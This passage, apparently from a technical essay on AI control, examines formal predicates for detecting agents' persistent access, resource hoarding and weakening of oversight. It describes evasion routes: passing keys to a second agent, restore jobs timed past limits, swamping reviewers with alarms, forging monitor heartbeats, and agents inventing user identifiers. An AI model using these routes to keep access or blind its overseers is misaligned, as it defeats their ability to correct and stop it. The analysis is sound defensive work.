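As before, the company can either approve the backup service's persistent access or add a central off switch. But an approval also covers whatever runs inside the service, so an agent that takes control of one of the copies can keep its access under an approval meant for backups. And an intruder who reached a central switch could stop all five copies.

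Counting the unused key as persistent access seems right, even though it is counterintuitive. A precursor has to become true before the harm, and an unused key works as well as one the agent uses daily. If the designer adds "and the agent has used the key", the verifier finds nothing until the agent is already acting, which shortens the lead time. A better fix would be for the server to reject any key that has gone unused for 30 days. But a disaster recovery key may go unused for years, and the company might discover only during a disaster that it had expired.

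The helpful administrator causes trouble because the formula requires access to stay absent whatever anyone does, and "anyone" includes people who want the agent back. The designer can replace *access* in the formula with

access ∧ ¬regranted

where *regranted* is true if an entitled person has approved the access since the revocation. The revised predicate no longer counts a free decision by the overseers as a failure of revocation. It also misses every case in which the agent tricked the administrator, because a mistaken approval looks the same in the records as a sound one. Requiring a second approver and a two-day wait makes deception harder, but it also delays every agent that lost its account by accident.

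When nobody knows about the access, the formula is too lenient because it requires only that a successful strategy exists, not that anyone would start it. Limiting what the revoker can observe doesn't fix this, since "delete K, then J, then T" is a fixed list that works without any observations. We can fix it by letting the revoker act only after an event that would prompt real administrators to act, such as an alarm. If the agent never triggers one, its access then counts as persistent for every k. But the verdict now depends on a model of what people notice, which is much harder to justify than a list of operations. *Law at the Speed of AI* states, without giving figures, that most organisations now contain AI agents they have not approved, often without their directors' knowledge. A company can avoid relying on anyone's attention by rebuilding its servers and replacing all keys every week,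 but this also interrupts harmless work each time.

The job that erases records is a version of an example from Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Deleting the agent's token does end its access, so the original predicate is false. The revised predicate also requires that no harm occurs during the revocation or afterwards:

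¬⟨⟨revoker^k⟩⟩ ( ¬harm U ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G≤h (¬access ∧ ¬harm) )

The minimum number of operations needed to revoke access rises from one to two, because the revoker must disable the job as well as delete the token. Lu recommends disabling the triggered task before stopping the agent. The problem with this repair is that it relies on the word *harm*. Engineers use the same mechanism for good purposes, such as making a standby server take over when the main one stops responding, so the designer has to say which triggered actions are harmful, a judgment that precursors were supposed to make unnecessary.

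The reference revoker already had to keep the payment service running, but nobody at this company thought to add payroll. Once payroll is on the list of services to keep running, the revoker must follow another of Lu's rules, that a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. If the replacement takes three weeks to set up and the revoker has eight hours, the access counts as persistent. The verdict can then change without the agent doing anything, for instance when the last employee who could run payroll by hand retires. Someone also has to decide how much disruption the company would accept. If it would accept none, almost every useful agent has persistent access.

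### Searching for plans that the predicate permits

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Something similar happens to a predicate when a planner, a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan, can choose only plans the predicate permits.

Suppose a company scores server maintenance plans by the hours of downtime they prevent each month. It forbids any plan that leaves an agent with access requiring more than two operations to revoke, and it checks this predicate for each agent separately.

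| Plan | Hours saved | Operations really needed | Predicate's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a new token for each repair. | 60 | 1 | Permitted |
| Keep T and J. | 80 | 2 | Permitted |
| Keep T, J and K. | 95 | 3 | Forbidden |
| Keep T and J, and give K to a second agent. | 94 | 3 | Permitted |

The predicate is wrong only about the plan with the second agent. The first agent has T and J, which take two deletions to remove, and the second has K, which takes one, so each agent is within the limit. But K can still recreate J. The planner chooses this plan because it scores highest of the three plans the predicate permits.

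If one in every 1,000 plans that people write is like this, the predicate and human judgement would agree on 99.9% of ordinary plans in a test, but on none of the plans that the planner chooses. K saves hours because it restores access reliably, which also makes it hard to revoke. The predicate removes plans in which it detects that advantage, so the best remaining plans are likely to be ones in which the advantage goes undetected.

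The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to choose an unsafe one that the predicate wrongly permits. Suppose the predicate wrongly permits 1 plan in 1,000, and each of these scores higher than any safe plan. A planner that compares n independent plans then chooses an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000.

A planner can also stay just inside a limit. If access only has to be absent for a week, the predicate permits a job that restores the token after eight days. If each agent may have access that takes two operations to revoke, 20 unconnected agents may together have access that takes 40 operations to revoke. Treating all the agents that can pass keys to one another as a single subject rules out the plan with the second agent, and limiting the total number of operations needed to revoke all agents'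 access rules out the plan with 20.

Nobody can fix the predicate in advance to cover a route that is missing from the world model. A control that doesn't depend on the agent's plan may still help. Lu points out that blocking the public internet with a network rule doesn't require understanding how the agent plans to do its task. Such a rule stops every route that needs the public internet, including those nobody thought of, but only if the rule itself has no flaws.

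None of this requires deceptive intent. According to Lu, an agent under evaluation has a goal, no prescribed method and many chances to retry, which together create strong pressure to find some route that works. The invented user identifiers in the customer-service tests mentioned earlier are a simple example. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that these inventions accounted for most of the tasks that agents completed unsafely. Nobody had trained these agents to defeat the verifier, so a planner optimised against it might find less obvious routes.

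Agreement on ordinary plans is weak evidence that the predicate matches the intended concept, so people should also compare the predicate with human judgement on plans the planner has chosen. They could keep a second predicate for audits, which the planner never has to satisfy, and closely examine any plan that passes the first but fails the second. However, once people reject plans for failing the second predicate and let the planner try again, they are also selecting for plans that pass it.

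### How many alarms are real

One response to missed cases is to make the predicate broader. This produces more false alarms, and when real cases are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can swamp them. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 creates persistent access, and a predicate flags 99% of those tasks and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million tasks, we would expect:

| | Creates persistent access | Harmless |
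|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take the company about 1,680 hours, roughly a year of work for one person. The 1% false-alarm rate assumed here is also optimistic. The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tried on recorded runs flagged 29% of the harmless ones.

The company could skip the review and block every task that triggers an alarm. It would then lose 101 harmless tasks for each real case of persistent access it blocked. Blocking is worthwhile if one such case would harm the company more than losing those 101 tasks, which is plausible for an agent that could erase all the company's records and doubtful for one that can only read unimportant files.

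A second check on the flagged tasks helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about half would be real. Missed cases would rise from one to two. But two predicates that rely on the same world model will often be wrong about the same tasks, and then the second check removes few false alarms.

The right level of caution also depends on where the agent is running. Lu suggests flagging more uncertain events in selected high-risk tests, whereas monitoring of deployed systems has to limit review work and unnecessary interruptions. The arithmetic supports this, because if 1 task in 100 creates persistent access during a high-risk test, the same predicate raises 99 real alarms and 99 false ones in 10,000 tasks.

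Cautious checks can also use many more tokens and leave the whole task unfinished. In tests by Sah and colleagues, a language model checked each proposed action, and the agent could revise a rejected one up to three times. These agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without the checks. After at least one rejection, they completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in complicated retail tasks. The two models in the study were small, and a stronger model might recover more often.

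### Testing a predicate before relying on it

People have to compare a predicate's results with their own judgments to tell whether it captures the intended concept. A proof that a plan satisfies the predicate does not show this.

The simplest test uses labeled scenarios. People describe a situation, such as one of the six boundary cases, and decide whether it should count before they see the formula. If the predicate classifies 299 randomly chosen scenarios correctly, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of scenarios drawn in the same way. This bound does not apply to scenarios that a planner has selected.

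Labelled scenarios may not distinguish between two formulas that are both plausible. In that case a model checker can search for a trace on which the formulas disagree, and people can judge the trace. Consider two ways to require that an agent's token goes away:

- F G ¬valid: from some moment on, the token is never valid.
- F ¬valid ∧ G (¬valid → G ¬valid): the token becomes invalid at some point, and once it is invalid it stays invalid.

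Suppose an administrator deletes the token, a job issues a new one, and the administrator then permanently deletes the new token and the job. This trace satisfies the upper formula but not the lower one. People who have never studied logic can say whether they would accept an agent whose token came back once.

Engineers reviewing a specification may judge traces more reliably than formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people understand temporal logic, some participants thought a formula like the upper one ruled out any return, which it does not. Participants also had trouble with "until" and with formulas that describe only the present state. Two misreadings of "until" may affect even experienced users. An engineer who reviews a specification by reading it may therefore approve it while misunderstanding what it requires.

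Another way to test a specification is to introduce deliberate faults, called mutations, into the program and see whether the specification exposes them. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) does this for Dafny, a language in which developers write a specification alongside the code and a verifier checks the code against it. In the paper's opening example, a program should return every item that appears in both of two lists, but the specification requires only that each returned item be in both. Deleting the code that collects the items makes the program always return an empty list, and the verifier still accepts it.

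Amaral and colleagues' tool makes 40 kinds of small change to a program. They ran it on 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 of the changed versions that the verifier still accepted, and found five weak specifications, about one in every 241 lines of code. Many accepted changes are harmless because the altered program behaves exactly as before, so a person has to check each one. Amaral and colleagues describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that alters the specification instead. If a program also satisfies a stricter version, the original specification may have been too weak. IronSpec found two faults this way in 14 pieces of code.

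The same idea works for access. Take an agent that has only T and J, so that two deletions end its access. The predicate says that access is persistent if two are not enough. We can then change the scenario and check the verdict:

| Change | Persistent afterwards? | Predicate that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add K on a second machine. | Yes | One that searches only the server |
| Add K, but give it to another agent. | Yes | One that examines each agent separately |
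| Add K, but let it recreate J only after eight days. | Yes | One that checks for a return only within a week |
| Add an expired copy of T. | No | One that counts expired tokens |

All these tests depend on the labels, so several experts should judge each scenario without seeing the formula or one another's answers. Raw agreement can mislead when most scenarios are harmless. If 95% are, two people labeling at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so a test set needs a good share of difficult cases. If experts still disagree after discussion, the concept is unsettled, and the company has to choose a rule.

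Independence also requires judges who don't share blind spots. Sah and colleagues used a program to label unsafe behaviour and cross-checked its labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models they were testing. Lu warns that reviewers may agree because they rely on the same incorrect information.

### What Agent-C's perfect scores measure

Agent-C enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent may read an order only after confirming the customer's identity, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Each time the agent proposes an action, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace so far into logic, and a solver checks whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with that action added. If not, the agent has to produce a different action.

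They tested it on τ-bench, the same customer-service benchmark that Sah and colleagues used. "Conformance" is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and "utility" the share in which it followed them and also completed the task. On ordinary retail tasks, the results were:

| Agent | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
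| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 42.1% |

Enforcement made these agents more useful, whereas agents in the other study rarely finished a task safely. Agent-C uses a solver instead of the language model Sah and colleagues used, and Agent-C keeps steering the agent towards a permitted action. The two studies also differ in their agents, simulated customers and definitions of a violation, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the enforcement method.

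Kamath and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate a second set from the written policy, a list of tools and an example. With Qwen3-8B as the agent on ordinary retail tasks, both sets produced 100% conformance and 42.11% utility. Kamath and colleagues conclude that language models can effectively translate written policies into formal rules.

Agent-C's perfect conformance figure does not show that its rules are good. The Agent-C paper proves that every run that ends normally complies with the rules, but the proof holds whether the rules are good or bad. Even a rule that permitted everything would produce perfect conformance. Utility is better evidence, since a rule that blocked too much would lower it. But a rule that permits too much can go unnoticed when customers make only ordinary requests.

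Kamath and colleagues also created 34 tasks in which a customer tries to get something forbidden, such as cancelling a stranger's reservation. With the handwritten rules, Agent-C prevented harm in all 34, though this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8% on similar tasks. The paper reports results for the generated rules only on ordinary tasks.

Rules with the same scores can give different results on the same trace. The appendix prints both versions of the rule for looking up a customer's details. The handwritten rule requires that the agent has identified a customer and that the details belong to that customer. The generated rule, as printed, requires only that the agent has identified someone by email. It would therefore allow the agent to open Ben's details after a customer identifies herself as Ana, which the handwritten rule forbids. The generated rule is printed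 without its closing brackets, so the full version in the project's code may include the missing check.

The generated rule also begins with six conditions about other actions, such as cancelling an order or changing its address. Each requires an earlier lookup of a customer's details, and the rule joins them with "or". In Agent-C's language, a condition of this kind is true if its action never happens. An agent that changes an address without any lookup therefore satisfies the whole group as long as it never cancels an order. Kamath and colleagues describe these conditions as additional checks that the rules for other tools already cover, and consider both versions correct. The other rules may block the address change, but deleting the whole group would not change the verdict on most runs. Mutation tests reveal this kind of weakness.

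### Acquiring resources

Much of this method carries over to other precursors. An agent that gathers money or computing power can do more damage later, so a specification may forbid it to acquire resources beyond what its task needs. We can reuse the revocation-survival definition by replacing "access is absent" with "the agent holds no more than R":

¬⟨⟨revoker^k⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G≤h (holdings ≤ R)

The revoker, the limits k and h, and the treatment of connected agents as one subject stay the same, but defining *holdings* takes new work. An agent either has access to a server or doesn't, whereas resources come in amounts, and nearly every task needs some. The designer has to choose a unit that covers both money and computing time, or set a separate limit for each.

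An agent can also easily get round a limit on what it holds at any one moment. Suppose an agent may hold up to $500, and it receives and spends $40 a day. After 20 days it has spent $800, although its balance has never exceeded $40. The specification therefore needs a trace predicate for total spending as well as a state predicate for the balance. Revocation is also weaker for money, because an administrator can freeze an account but may be unable to recover what the agent has already spent.

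Some resources aren't recorded in any account. Lu notes that when an agent's intended route fails, another service or agent may become useful to it. A person who owes the agent a favour could be useful in the same way. Leaving these resources out of *holdings* gives a planner an unmodelled route, but including them requires measuring them, and nobody has a way to do that.

### Disabling oversight

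Oversight consists of things that people can do, such as noticing an action in time and stopping the agent. On one definition, an agent's overseers have lost some oversight in state s if either ability is worse than it was in the starting state s₀:

weaker(s) = cost(s) > cost(s₀) ∨ delay(s) > delay(s₀)

Here ∨ means "or", *cost* is the least revocation cost, and *delay* is the longest time a hidden action can go undetected. Methods for computing both already exist for finite models. The definition covers an agent that deletes a log and one that removes an administrator's right to close accounts.

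The predicate is also true after a power cut that the agent didn't cause. This is reasonable for a precursor, since people are less able to respond whatever the cause. To know whether the agent is to blame, the company needs a separate trace predicate that links the loss to the agent's actions.

An agent can weaken oversight without tampering with any control. Suppose reviewers can examine 200 alarms a day, and the agent works in a way that triggers 2,000. Every log is intact and every off switch works, but reviewers see only one alarm in ten. The predicate misses this unless *delay* includes the time an alarm waits for a person. A very cautious access predicate could supply the false alarms that help an agent weaken oversight.

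The evidence for this precursor also comes from the system the agent may be disabling. A monitor the agent has switched off cannot report that it is off. Lu recommends keeping monitors and their records where no agent can alter them, and stopping the activity when people can no longer monitor it adequately. In practice, the monitor can send a regular signal, and the overseers can treat a missing signal as an alarm. The job that erased the company's records used the same mechanism, which has a corresponding weakness here. An agent that can forge the signal can switch off the monitor without anyone noticing, so the agent must not be able to reach the key that signs it.
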